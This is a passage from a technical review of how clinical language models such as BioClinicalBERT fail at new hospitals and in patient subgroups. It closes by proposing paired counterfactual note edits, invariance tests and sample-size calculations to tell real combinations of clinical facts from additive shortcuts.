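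In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) tested a model that estimated a patient's average blood pressure in intensive care from other data, such as heart rate and blood tests. They trained it on 7,167 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it at new hospitals, using 1,060 patients from the multi-hospital eICU database. Their main measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the overall average for every patient, and negative for anything worse.

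The model explained about a quarter of the variation in systolic pressure between patients in Boston ($R^2$ = 0.248 on MIMIC-III) but none of it elsewhere ($R^2$ = −0.024 on eICU). When the model was limited to 16 measurements that both databases record, $R^2$ fell from 0.214 to −0.115. Azam and Singh conclude that even universal measurements relate to blood pressure differently across institutions.

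The cause of the failure is less clear. $R^2$ can be negative because average pressures differ at the new hospitals, even if every relation between the measurements stays the same. Azam and Singh adjusted the predictions with a straight-line correction, but this raised $R^2$ only to 0.024. By their description, they fitted the correction on MIMIC-III patients, so it could not account for how the new hospitals differed.

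The version with 16 measurements may not be worse than the full model either. Its typical error on eICU was smaller (17.3 mmHg against 18.7), but its $R^2$ was lower. This can't happen on the same patients, so the two scores probably come from different sets of patients. Azam and Singh had also dropped six drug variables that eICU lacked, including beta-blockers and drugs that raise blood pressure, so the model had little information about treatment, which often explains a patient's blood pressure.

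### The missing test in BioClinicalBERT

Watson, Patel, Chung, Cho and their respective colleagues measured how well BioClinicalBERT predicted, or which words affected its predictions. They did not report whether its response to a fall in blood pressure changes when the same note mentions a new drug. The closest experiment is by Tanwar and colleagues, but they changed only the temperature, so they could not have detected an interaction between two facts. Detecting one here would require changing the fall in blood pressure and the drug separately, and then together.

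## Measured failures in patient subgroups

Researchers have found that models similar to BioClinicalBERT often perform worse in some groups than in others when patients are grouped by age, sex, ethnicity and other features. The models may have learned shortcuts that fail in those groups, but the gaps can also have causes unrelated to how a model uses the text.

### Gaps by sex, ethnicity and insurance

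Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) pretrained their own BERT on MIMIC-III notes for an early study, *Hurtful Words*. They started from SciBERT, a model pretrained on scientific papers, so the result resembles BioClinicalBERT but isn't the same model. They froze their model and passed its vectors, along with each patient's age and three illness-severity scores, to a separate classifier for each of 57 tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to identify each of 28 diagnoses or groups of diagnoses, once from all of a patient's notes and once from a single early note.

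For each task, they compared recall between groups. They also compared specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. These are the numbers of tasks with a statistically significant gap:

| Group | Recall gaps | Share with higher recall in this group | Specificity gaps | Share with higher specificity in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 62% | 20 | 80% |
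| English speakers | 7 | 29% | 9 | 89% |
| White | 4 | 75% | 12 | 17% |
| Black | 5 | 20% | 11 | 18% |
| Hispanic | 7 | 0% | 20 | 100% |
| Asian | 8 | 62% | 8 | 50% |
| Medicare | 33 | 85% | 48 | 6% |
| Medicaid | 20 | 20% | 30 | 83% |
| Private insurance | 15 | 7% | 40 | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gaps often favor the majority group. Recall was lower for women than for men in eight of the 13 tasks with a gap, and lower for Hispanic patients in all seven tasks with a gap for that group. Language is an exception, with higher recall for patients who didn't speak English in five of seven tasks.

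The insurance gaps are the most numerous, but they don't show that the model misread anyone's notes. Patients on Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 or older, usually had higher recall and lower specificity, so the model was flagging more of them, sick or not. Any model with a single cut-off will tend to do this in a group with more disease. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 40 or 10 percent, these risks are exactly right, and the hospital flags everyone at 40 percent:

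| | Group with more disease | Group with less disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at 40% risk | 50% | 10% |
| Recall | 80% | 31% |
| Specificity | 60% | 93% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The model finds 80 percent of the cases in one group and 31 percent in the other, although every predicted risk is correct. In the second group, most cases occur among the many patients with a 10 percent risk. Hispanic and privately insured patients had lower recall and higher specificity, which is consistent with this explanation.

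The gaps for women and Black patients are harder to explain this way, because the models tended to do worse on both measures for both groups. However, Black patients had only five recall gaps, and 57 tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce about three by chance. Zhang and colleagues also compared each ethnic group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes chance findings more likely. Still, they report that many of the ethnicity and insurance gaps remained after correcting for multiple testing. The study tested only versions of BERT, so it doesn't show whether a word-count model would have the same gaps.

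Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, looked for gaps in three newer systems that combine text with structured data. The first predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay in MIMIC-III:

| Patients | Deaths in test set | AUROC | AUPRC | 95% interval for AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 193 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Women | 166 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.50–0.66 |
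| White | 253 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Black | 24 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Hispanic | 8 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.43–0.99 |
| Asian | 9 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.26–0.94 |

The only statistically significant difference among those tested was between White and Black patients, and it depends on 24 deaths among Black patients. Part of the difference may reflect Black patients' lower death rate (9 percent, against 11 percent in White patients), because AUPRC tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer. The system also uses vital signs, so the cause may not be in the notes.

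The second system uses records from a German hospital to predict whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days. AUPRC was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women, although failure was slightly more common at women's visits. Roller and colleagues suggest that creatinine, a waste product used to judge kidney function, may be partly responsible. Muscle produces creatinine, so the same level can mean worse kidney function in someone with little muscle. What the level indicates could therefore differ between subgroups, and the system used the raw level instead of an estimate adjusted for sex. But they didn't test this explanation, and the system's boosted trees could have learned the adjustment by combining sex with creatinine. The test set they describe also included only 114 women.

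### Causes other than a shortcut

AUROC depends on how widely risk varies within a group. In the invented example, it is only 0.62 in the second group because nine in ten patients have the same risk, so the model has no basis for ranking them. This may partly explain why the suicide models did little better than chance among veterans already at high risk. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of death within 30 days among intensive-care patients, AUROC was 0.95 at ages 18 to 49 and 0.85 at 80 or older. Young patients may be easier to rank because only a few are in obvious danger, while most of the oldest have some serious illness.

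A minority group's AUROC can also be higher because its patients vary more in risk. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery without reading notes. AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients, who made up less than 5 percent of the sample, and 0.86 for White patients. When the researchers included only White patients who resembled the Black patients in features such as age, pain and other illnesses, the AUROC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the matching. The remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but matching also reduced the number of patients, which made a difference harder to detect.

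Errors in the recorded outcomes also lower AUROC. Suppose a model picks out exactly the 100 patients in 1,000 who have a disease, for an AUROC of 1.00. If the records wrongly mark 20 of those patients as healthy and 20 healthy patients as sick, its measured AUROC falls to 0.89. A model that works equally well in two groups will therefore score lower in the group with more such errors. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) analyses one source of these errors, unequal testing. If clinicians test one group less often, the records will show more of its sick patients as healthy.

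The third system in Roller and colleagues' study sorts ambulance patients by urgency. In a manual check, they found that about 30 percent of the triage labels were wrong. Staff often rate children as more urgent than they are, so some of the system's predictions that were counted as failures in children may have been correct.

Some groups also have less detailed notes. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* describes models that identify a patient's race from the record. The models' performance gaps followed differences in how clinicians document patients, and group size alone did not explain the gaps. Missing information also seemed to matter in the ambulance data. Recall for the most urgent category was 86 percent overall but 67 percent when the record gave no age. The lower figure comes from only six patients, four of whom the system identified correctly.

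The results for children are also based on few cases. Without its added expert rules, the ambulance system identified five of the 18 most urgent children (28 percent), compared with 45 percent of the most urgent patients overall.

Adding more data may not close performance gaps between subgroups. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) used intensive-care records from many hospitals and found no significant relation between the number of patients added from a subgroup and the change in that subgroup's AUROC. At one hospital, every addition of data improved the overall AUROC but made the model worse for Black patients.

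An audit that finds no gap is also hard to interpret. It may have examined the wrong features, or the subgroup may have been too small for a gap to be detected (*KAISEN*, 2026).

### Survivors with a high predicted risk

Dividing patients by age, sex or ethnicity can miss the groups in which a model fails. Garcia-Agundez and Eickhoff (2022), in *When BERT Fails*, started from the model's errors instead. They selected 1,362 patients in MIMIC-III with one type of heart attack and a stay of more than eight days, of whom 178 died. They ran the notes from each day through a frozen copy of the Alsentzer model and trained a single-layer classifier on the vectors, repeating this 100 times with different splits of patients into training and test sets.

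Using notes from the first day, the classifiers correctly predicted 77 percent of the deaths but also predicted death for 55 percent of the survivors. Many of these errors involved the same 318 patients, about a quarter of the survivors, who almost always got a confident prediction of death. Compared with the rest of the patients, they were ten times as likely to have come in on a readmission, had eight times as many readmissions within the next 30 days, and stayed 35 percent longer. They also had more nursing notes, with different content.

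Garcia-Agundez and Eickhoff suspect that something in the notes misled the classifier. A signal that means different things in different subgroups could produce this pattern, as a long list of past illnesses might be a warning sign in a new patient but normal in someone who is often in hospital. But the frequent readmissions suggest that these survivors were sicker than the others, so a higher predicted risk was partly right.

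The training method also exaggerated their risk. The researchers balanced the training data so that half the patients had died, compared with 13 percent of the whole group. This multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 6.7, so a patient with a true risk of 20 percent would get a prediction of about 62 percent. The classifier would be wrong about the four in five such patients who survive. Balancing can't fully explain the confident predictions, though, because a prediction of 95 percent would still correspond to a true risk of about 74 percent. The study doesn't report how a fine-tuned model or a word-count model did on the same patients.

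Software can search automatically for patient groups in which a model performs poorly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) did this for a model that detects an enlarged heart. AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the groups the search found, but only from 0.82 to 0.88 across groups based on recorded patient data. A search through many groups will find some with poor results by chance, so researchers need to check those results on new patients.

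### Changing the demographic facts in a note

A counterfactual edit changes one fact in a note and keeps the rest the same. Because both versions of the note describe the same patient, differences in illness, labels or note length can't explain a change in the prediction. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2022) applies such edits to 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III.

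They tested three BERT-type models after fine-tuning them on the same notes. One was BioBERT, BioClinicalBERT's direct predecessor. CORe is BioBERT with extra pretraining on patient outcomes, and PubMedBERT was pretrained from scratch on medical papers. The table gives each model's AUROC for death in hospital, followed by its average predicted risk of death after each edit:

| | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
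|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
| Male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| Transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |
| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Hispanic | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| Asian | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.330 |

The models differed most in how age affected their predictions. BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed with age, except in patients over 90. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90. CORe's followed the death rates in the training data most closely, including their peaks and troughs. These differences are not visible in the three models' AUROCs, which are within 0.02 of each other.

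Van Aken and colleagues found that changing a patient's sex or ethnicity in the notes moved the average predicted risk of death by less than 0.02, but they give no confidence intervals. Predicted diagnoses changed more noticeably, especially in PubMedBERT, the model with the highest AUROC. Mentioning any ethnicity, including White, lowered the predicted risk of death. Notes that mention ethnicity may differ from other notes in other ways, and the models may be using the mention partly as a sign of those differences.

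Averages over all patients can't show whether a model combines a demographic fact with the rest of the note. If editing that fact raised the predicted risk by 10 points in half the patients and lowered it by 10 points in the other half, the average would stay the same. Some edits also create very unlikely patients, such as a 25-year-old with dementia who lives in a nursing home.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) swapped only the patient's race in 120 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. They found that five newer generative models changed their triage rating in 6.2 to 10.6 percent of readings, mostly towards more urgent care for the Black version of the patient. Accuracy was about equal for the two versions, so comparing accuracy between groups would have missed the effect. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports that OpenEvidence, a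 tool that many American doctors use, gave consistent advice on triage, tests and treatment across 20 demographic labels, but not on mental-health screening.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested BioClinicalBERT by hiding a word in 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, inserting different combinations of race and sex, and comparing the probabilities the model gave to particular words. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" were less likely for Black patients than for White men, while "agitated" was less likely for Black patients and more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. Of 32 significant findings, 21 went against the word frequencies in each group's notes, so Soetan concludes that the model creates most of the bias instead of inheriting it.

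The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper's tables list 17 significant findings, not 32. The word frequencies for Asian patients are all multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, consistent with a sample of only 2,100 tokens. In a sample that small, a single use of "agitated" would reverse the comparison with White patients. The audit also tests the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether these associations affect predictions of death or discharge.

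### Equal AUROC with different calibration

A model can have the same AUROC in two groups and still be unsafe for one of them. Suppose half the men and half the women in a hospital have a true risk of 40 percent, and the rest have a risk of 10 percent. The model gives men the correct risks but halves them for women, to 20 and 5 percent. This doesn't change how the women rank against each other, so AUROC is 0.70 for each sex. But if the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 30 percent, it will flag half the men and none of the women.

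*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* also measures ranking errors between groups, using the probability that a patient from one group who has the outcome ranks above a patient from the other group who does not. In this example, that probability is 0.92 for men with the outcome against women without it, but only 0.48 for women with the outcome against men without it. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall AUROC is still 0.70 because the two errors cancel out.

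Real models can have milder versions of this problem. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, AUROC varied only from 0.88 to 0.91 by race, but predicted and observed risk differed by 2.4 percentage points in Black patients and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction in patients of other or unknown race. The three models that van Aken and colleagues tested had similar AUROCs, but their average predicted risks for the same patients were about 12, 24 and 33 percent, so at most one of them can match the true death rate.

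### Words that change their force between specialties

Patients in different departments also have different kinds of notes, and the same word can have different connotations in each. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained models to classify the tone of short extracts as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable to the patient) or neutral. Their best model was based on GatorTron, a clinical encoder about three times as large as BioClinicalBERT. After training on obstetric notes from Mount Sinai, it scored an F1 of 0.96 on other obstetric notes, but only 0.66 on MIMIC-IV notes from a mix of specialties.

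Clinicians labelled "difficult" as neutral when it described a baby's delivery, but as stigmatizing in "difficult historian", which means a patient who can't give a clear account of their illness. A contextual model can use the next word to distinguish these uses, but it may not learn to if its training notes contain only one of them.

Factors other than specialty may also have contributed to the drop. The two sets of notes came from different hospitals, and Landi and colleagues sampled them differently. They chose 1,015 obstetric extracts at random, so common words appeared most often, but took five extracts from MIMIC-IV for each of 55 words. Thirteen of those words never appeared in the obstetric notes.

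A model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.80, but 0.71 when tested on obstetric notes. This drop was smaller than the other, from 0.96 to 0.66, which Landi and colleagues describe as 44 percent but is actually 31 percent. They conclude that specialty matters more than hospital, but each test changed both at once.

### When a model should react to age or sex

A prediction can change with a patient's age without being biased. Older patients are more likely to die of many illnesses, and age can change the meaning of another finding, such as blood pressure after an injury. A model that isn't given a patient's age may underestimate the risk for older patients. But models can also use age badly. The models van Aken and colleagues tested predicted a higher risk of abnormal heart rhythm at 73 than at 74, which makes no medical sense. The researchers attribute this to BERT-type models' difficulty with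 numbers.

Predictions that vary with a patient's sex can also be correct. BioBERT gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which van Aken and colleagues consider plausible because of differences in anatomy. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies found doctors underdiagnose heart disease in women, so a model trained on recorded diagnoses could overestimate the difference between the sexes.

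Differences between ethnic groups in medical records often reflect living conditions and access to care. When van Aken and colleagues added "African American" to notes, CORe and BioBERT predicted lower probabilities for many diagnoses. The researchers warn that doctors might then order fewer tests for African American patients.

Suppose 20 percent of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors test 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, choosing patients at random. If the records count untested patients as healthy, they will show disease rates of 18 and 10 percent. A model that predicts 10 percent for the second group matches the records but gives half the true rate. Using it to decide whom to test would keep the second group undertested. The prediction could still help a laboratory estimate how many positive results to expect, as long as testing stays the same.

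The clearest sign of a demographic shortcut in van Aken and colleagues' results is the lower predicted risk of death for transgender patients. Only seven training notes mentioned that a patient was transgender, and they think the prediction fell because most of those patients were young. Being transgender shouldn't lower an 80-year-old's predicted risk for that reason, since the note already gives their age. The average effect was small, at most 0.016.

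Removing demographic information from a model is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove information about sex by pretraining their BERT against a second network trained to identify the patient's sex from BERT's vectors. The number of tasks with recall gaps between men and women fell from 13 to nine, but the number with specificity gaps stayed at 20, and a new classifier could still extract information about sex. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success changing such information inside three generative models. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, they found that information about gender was concentrated in particular feed-forward layers, and altering it there changed the patient descriptions that the models wrote. Removing information about sex completely, if it were possible, might make some predictions worse. A kidney model, for example,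 needs this information to interpret a creatinine level.

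## Experiments that could separate the two explanations

Many of the experiments run so far would give similar results whether BioClinicalBERT combines the facts about each patient or only adds up correlations that hold on average. The table shows the expected results of each kind of experiment. A "No" in the last column means that both explanations predict the same result.

| Experiment | If the model combines facts | If it adds up average correlations | Do the predictions differ? |
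|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words in training and test notes | AUROC may fall a little | AUROC may fall a little, as phrases like "no fever" break up | No |
| Compare AUROC between subgroups | Gaps, because some groups are harder to rank | Gaps, because some cues mislead | No |
| Test at another hospital | A drop, because patients and care differ | A drop, because wording and correlations differ | No |
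| Edit only the blood pressure | The risk changes | The risk changes | No |
| Edit the blood pressure and the patient's group, separately and together | A fall has different effects in the two groups | A fall has the same effect in both | Yes |
| Reverse the link between a note's source and the outcome | Little change, if the model relies on clinical facts | A large drop, if the model relies on the source's style | Only for cues tied to the source |
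| Remove an internal feature | Removing a feature for the combination makes the two effects equal | The effects were equal already | Yes, if someone can find such a feature |

A real combination of facts might even survive shuffling, because a model can combine "hypotensive" and "amlodipine" in any order.

### The paired-edit test

The most direct test changes two facts in the same note, a signal and the patient's group. The signal should be one whose meaning probably differs between the groups, such as a fall in blood pressure in patients who have just started a blood pressure drug (group B) and in patients who haven't (group A). Researchers write four versions of the note, with or without the fall and with or without the new drug, and keep everything else the same.

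An invented note might read: "Tired since morning. BP 124/78, usually 160s. Started amlodipine last week. No chest pain." In the versions with stable pressure, the reading becomes 162/92. In the versions for group A, "amlodipine" becomes "loratadine", an allergy drug that has little effect on blood pressure.

Let $s$ be the model's log-odds for a version of the note. The test computes

$$D = \big[s(\text{B, fall}) - s(\text{B, stable})\big] - \big[s(\text{A, fall}) - s(\text{A, stable})\big]$$

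The first bracket is the effect of the fall in group B, and the second is its effect in group A. The difference between them is the interaction score described earlier for pairs of words, applied here to two facts. It equals $b_3$, the coefficient of the product term, which is zero in an additive model. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the same difference of differences to detect interactions.

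Applied to the two models of the invented hospital, where a fall is dangerous in group A and reassuring in group B, the test gives these log-odds:

| | Model with the product term | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| A, stable | −2.94 | −2.73 |
| A, fall | −1.73 | −1.96 |
| B, stable | −1.99 | −2.53 |
| B, fall | −3.18 | −1.76 |
| Effect of the fall in A | +1.21 | +0.77 |
| Effect of the fall in B | −1.19 | +0.77 |
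| $D$ | −2.40 | 0 |

The calculation has to use log-odds. Under the additive model, a fall raises the probability by 6.2 percentage points in group A and 7.3 in group B. That difference looks like an interaction, although the model has none.

Logistic regression on raw counts of single words is a useful control because its $D$ is exactly zero. Let $x$ be the word counts in the version for group A with stable pressure, $u$ the change in counts from editing the blood pressure, $v$ the change from editing the drug, and $w$ the model's weights. The intercept cancels, which leaves

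$$D = w\cdot(x+u+v) - w\cdot(x+v) - w\cdot(x+u) + w\cdot x = 0$$

This holds as long as the two edits change separate words. If the control gives a nonzero result, the edits or the code contain a mistake. Other versions of the model can give nonzero results for uninteresting reasons. Many TF-IDF programs rescale every note's vector to the same length, which creates a small interaction between all the words. A model that counts phrases can also give a nonzero result if the two edits are next to each other. FastText gives zero if it uses single words and all four versions of the note have the same number of them.

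The whole note should fit in BioClinicalBERT's 512-token window, because pooling chunks can by itself produce a nonzero $D$. In the earlier two-chunk example, the fall added 0.3 to the pooled risk with or without the new drug. This gives a $D$ of −0.06 on the log-odds scale, although the model never compared the drug with the fall.

The test needs more than one note, because the interaction between two facts can depend on the rest of the text. Tsang and colleagues keep the computation manageable by measuring the interaction in two contexts, the full input and a blank baseline. A few hundred real notes would better represent the contexts that matter in a hospital. Researchers should also repeat the test with other drug names and with models trained from different random seeds, and report both the average of $D$ and how much it varies.

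### Comparing the result with real patients

A transformer will give a nonzero $D$ for almost any pair of edits. Tsang and colleagues discuss a film review that contains "bad" and "awful". Each word lowers the sentiment score, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their difference of differences is positive. A clinical model could treat "septic" and "intubated" the same way without having learned how the two conditions relate.

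Researchers can measure this background level with placebo edits, such as replacing loratadine with cetirizine, another allergy drug. If $D$ is no further from zero for amlodipine than for cetirizine, there is no evidence that the model uses the blood pressure drug to interpret the fall.

The sign of $D$ also has to match what happens to patients. Suppose a model gave $D = +1.0$ in the invented hospital. It would be combining the two facts but would still fail in a subgroup, because a fall would raise its predicted risk more after a new blood pressure drug, when it should raise it less.

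Researchers can estimate the true interaction by fitting a regression with a product term to the outcomes of real patients. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* includes such a term for sepsis and a score of organ failure. With two yes-or-no facts, the standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of $1/n$ over eight counts, the deaths and survivors in each of the four patient groups. For 10,000 patients in the invented hospital, it is 0.24, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −2.9 to −1.9. Most of that uncertainty comes from the group B patients with a fall, only 24 of whom died. With the same counts, researchers could not distinguish an interaction of −0.4 from zero.

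A good model could have a $D$ closer to zero than the estimated −2.40, because real patients in group B differ from those in group A in more than one drug, and other words in their notes, such as "BP now at goal", may carry part of the difference. Researchers should also check calibration on unedited notes in each of the four groups. If the model is well calibrated in all four but $D$ is near zero, it probably makes its predictions by adding up other words. That may be good enough for the hospital, but the predictions could become less accurate if doctors change how they write notes.

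### Writing believable edits

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test. It changed one vital sign or demographic fact at a time in 1,001 admission notes from MIMIC-IV, producing 166,731 edited notes. Eight generative models, with no training on the task, then predicted death and length of stay. When an edit made a vital sign more or less abnormal, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction 67 percent of the time on average. It did so 88 percent of the time on short templates that contained only the vital signs and demographic facts.

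Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that a "preference for holistic interpretation" partly explains why medical models' predictions changed little when full notes were edited. The predictions would also change little if the models made little use of the vital signs. One of the models, Meditron3-Phi4-14B, changed its prediction of death after only 0.6 percent of edits and was right about 41 percent of patients, in a group where 7 percent died.

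*DeVisE* also applies one scale of severity to every patient. A systolic pressure of 90 to 119 counts as normal, so changing 165 to 110 is supposed to lower the predicted risk for everyone. A model that had learned only this average rule would score perfectly, even on patients for whom such a fall is a warning sign. Because the edits change one fact at a time, they can't show whether the model treats those patients differently.

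Some of the edited values are also unrealistic. The researchers drew "very low" systolic pressures evenly from 1 to 70 and edited the diastolic pressure separately, so a note could contain an impossible reading such as 60/80. Systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. The researchers acknowledge that their sampling can produce rare values.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which asks language models to edit their own test cases, accepts an edit only if it is plausible, is limited in scope and changes the answer to the intended one. It rejects edits that are too dramatic or circular. In the blood pressure test, adding "pressure down as expected on new drug" would be circular, because it states the interpretation the model is supposed to work out. A good example of a limited edit comes from *MedEinst* (2026), where two versions of a case share a long list of symptoms, but the patient's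 history contains a collapsed lung in one and a blood clot in a deep vein in the other.

Even a small edit can contradict the rest of a note. If a blood pressure reading is changed from 98/60 to 162/92 but the word "hypotensive" remains in a later line, the contradiction itself may affect the model's output. Clinicians should therefore review a mix of edited and original notes without knowing which are which, and researchers should drop any edited notes the clinicians can easily pick out.

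### Edits that should change nothing

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should be irrelevant, such as a hospital's template, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the right answer and checks that the prediction changes accordingly. Researchers need both, because a model that gives every patient the same risk passes every invariance test.

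Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition. If $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed had some property $Z$ been $z$, a model $f$ is invariant to $Z$ when

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Someone has to decide which properties belong in $Z$. Heading format does, but a new blood pressure drug doesn't, because the prediction should depend on the drug. Veitch and colleagues warn that an invariant model ignores every part of the text that $Z$ affects, including parts that would be useful in every setting. For example, a model made invariant to a patient's age could no longer use age to interpret a blood pressure reading.

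Rewriting a note in another hospital's style is harder than changing a drug name. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A language model that imitates this clinician's style may add an invented blood pressure reading to another patient's note. To prevent this, the researchers give the model the patient's recorded vital signs and other data. This works only if those data account for the differences between the clinicians' patients, and if each clinician sees some patients of every kind.

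Veitch and colleagues also derive a check that needs no edited notes. If the label influences the text, as when doctors describe a diagnosis they have made, an invariant model should produce the same distribution of predictions at both hospitals among patients with the diagnosis, and among those without it. If the text influences the label, the distribution across all patients should in some cases be the same at both hospitals. These two requirements generally conflict when one hospital has a higher proportion of sick patients. Predicting death fits neither case neatly because the illness affects both the note and the death, so tests with carefully edited notes are easier to interpret for this task.

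### Changing the link in the data

Researchers can also expose a shortcut by making it fail on purpose. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) does this with notes from two institutions that differ in their language and in how often they document drug abuse. A model can learn to recognise the institution and use it to guess whether a note documents drug abuse.

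Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide software for such tests in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They selected training notes so that the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed this pattern in the test notes. For predicting death in MIMIC-III, accuracy in the worst group of patients was 0.37, below the 0.50 expected from a coin toss. Repeating or dropping training notes to remove the link between source and outcome raised this to 0.47. Most of the 15 more elaborate remedies did little better than ordinary training.

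Worst-group accuracy in detecting mentions of drug abuse was 0.83 even with ordinary training. Such mentions are usually explicit, so a shortcut helps the model less than it does in predicting death. Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy under the original link did not reliably predict accuracy after the reversal, even among models that differed only in their random seeds. They recommend this kind of stress test before a hospital uses a model.

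Veitch and colleagues found an even clearer failure in BERT, which they fine-tuned to predict which clothing reviews readers found helpful. In the training data, positive reviews were usually unhelpful. When they reversed that link strongly enough, accuracy fell below chance. The links in both studies were artificial, so the results show that the models will use an available shortcut, but they don't measure how strong the shortcuts in ordinary hospital data are.

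The same method can change how a fall in blood pressure relates to the risk of death. Among the invented hospital's 10,000 patients, group B has 600 with a fall, of whom 24 died, and 1,400 without one, of whom 168 died. Researchers could drop 440 of the 576 survivors with a fall and 103 of the 168 deaths without one. The risk of death in group B would then be 15 percent with a fall and 5 percent without one, as in group A.

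They would fine-tune one copy of BioClinicalBERT on the original data and another on the altered data, with training sets of equal size, and run the paired edits on both. If the model can learn the reversal, $D$ should be clearly negative for the first copy and near zero for the second. If it is near zero for both, the model did not learn a pattern that was in its training data. The comparison also guards against a test that never finds an interaction. The drawback is that only 89 of the 192 deaths in group B remain in the altered data. Tan and colleagues point out that the rarest category limits how much data is left after such selection.

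### Fair baselines

Every model in the comparison should get the same patients, the same text and a similar amount of tuning. If BioClinicalBERT uses the first 512 tokens, so should the word counts, with a second comparison on full notes to show what truncation costs. A series of increasingly capable baselines then narrows down where any gain comes from:

| Baseline | What could still explain a gain over it |
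|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single words | Phrases, longer context, combinations of facts, or pretraining |
| The same with two- and three-word phrases | Longer context, combinations of facts, or pretraining |
| The same with product terms for named facts, such as a fall and a new drug | Other combinations, longer context, or pretraining |
| FastText with word vectors pretrained on the same hospital notes | Mostly context and combinations |

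The third baseline matters most for this dispute. If it matches BioClinicalBERT in group B, a hospital can get the benefit of the interaction from a model whose weights anyone can read. However, someone has to choose the facts for this baseline in advance, while a transformer might find combinations that nobody thought of. Boosted trees trained on the same facts can search for some of these combinations.

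### Testing at a second hospital

A lower AUROC at a second hospital does little to separate the two explanations, so researchers should repeat the more specific tests there. They can swap the two hospitals' headings to see how much of the drop comes from templates. They should also re-estimate the interaction from the second hospital's outcomes, because its staff may treat falls in blood pressure sooner or later than staff at the first.

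### How many patients a subgroup needs

Subgroup AUROCs are often too uncertain to compare. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error. With $\theta$ for the AUROC, $n_1$ for the number of patients with the outcome and $n_0$ for the number without it,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

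$Q_1$ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both rank above one without it, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one patient with the outcome ranks above two without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as $\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$.

Take a subgroup of 500 patients, 50 of whom have the outcome, and an AUROC of 0.75. Then $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and $\theta^2$ is 0.5625, so

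$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 49 \times 0.0375 + 449 \times 0.0804}{50 \times 450}} \approx 0.041$$

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.67 to 0.83. If the model's AUROC is 0.75 in everyone else and 0.70 in this subgroup, a study of this size has only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference, even if the figure for everyone else is known exactly. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require about 290 patients with the outcome and 2,600 without it.

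Adding more patients without the outcome hardly helps. With 50 patients who have the outcome, the standard error would be 0.040 even if the number without it were unlimited. More patients are needed when both groups are samples of limited size. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 requires 652 patients with the outcome and 652 without it in each group.

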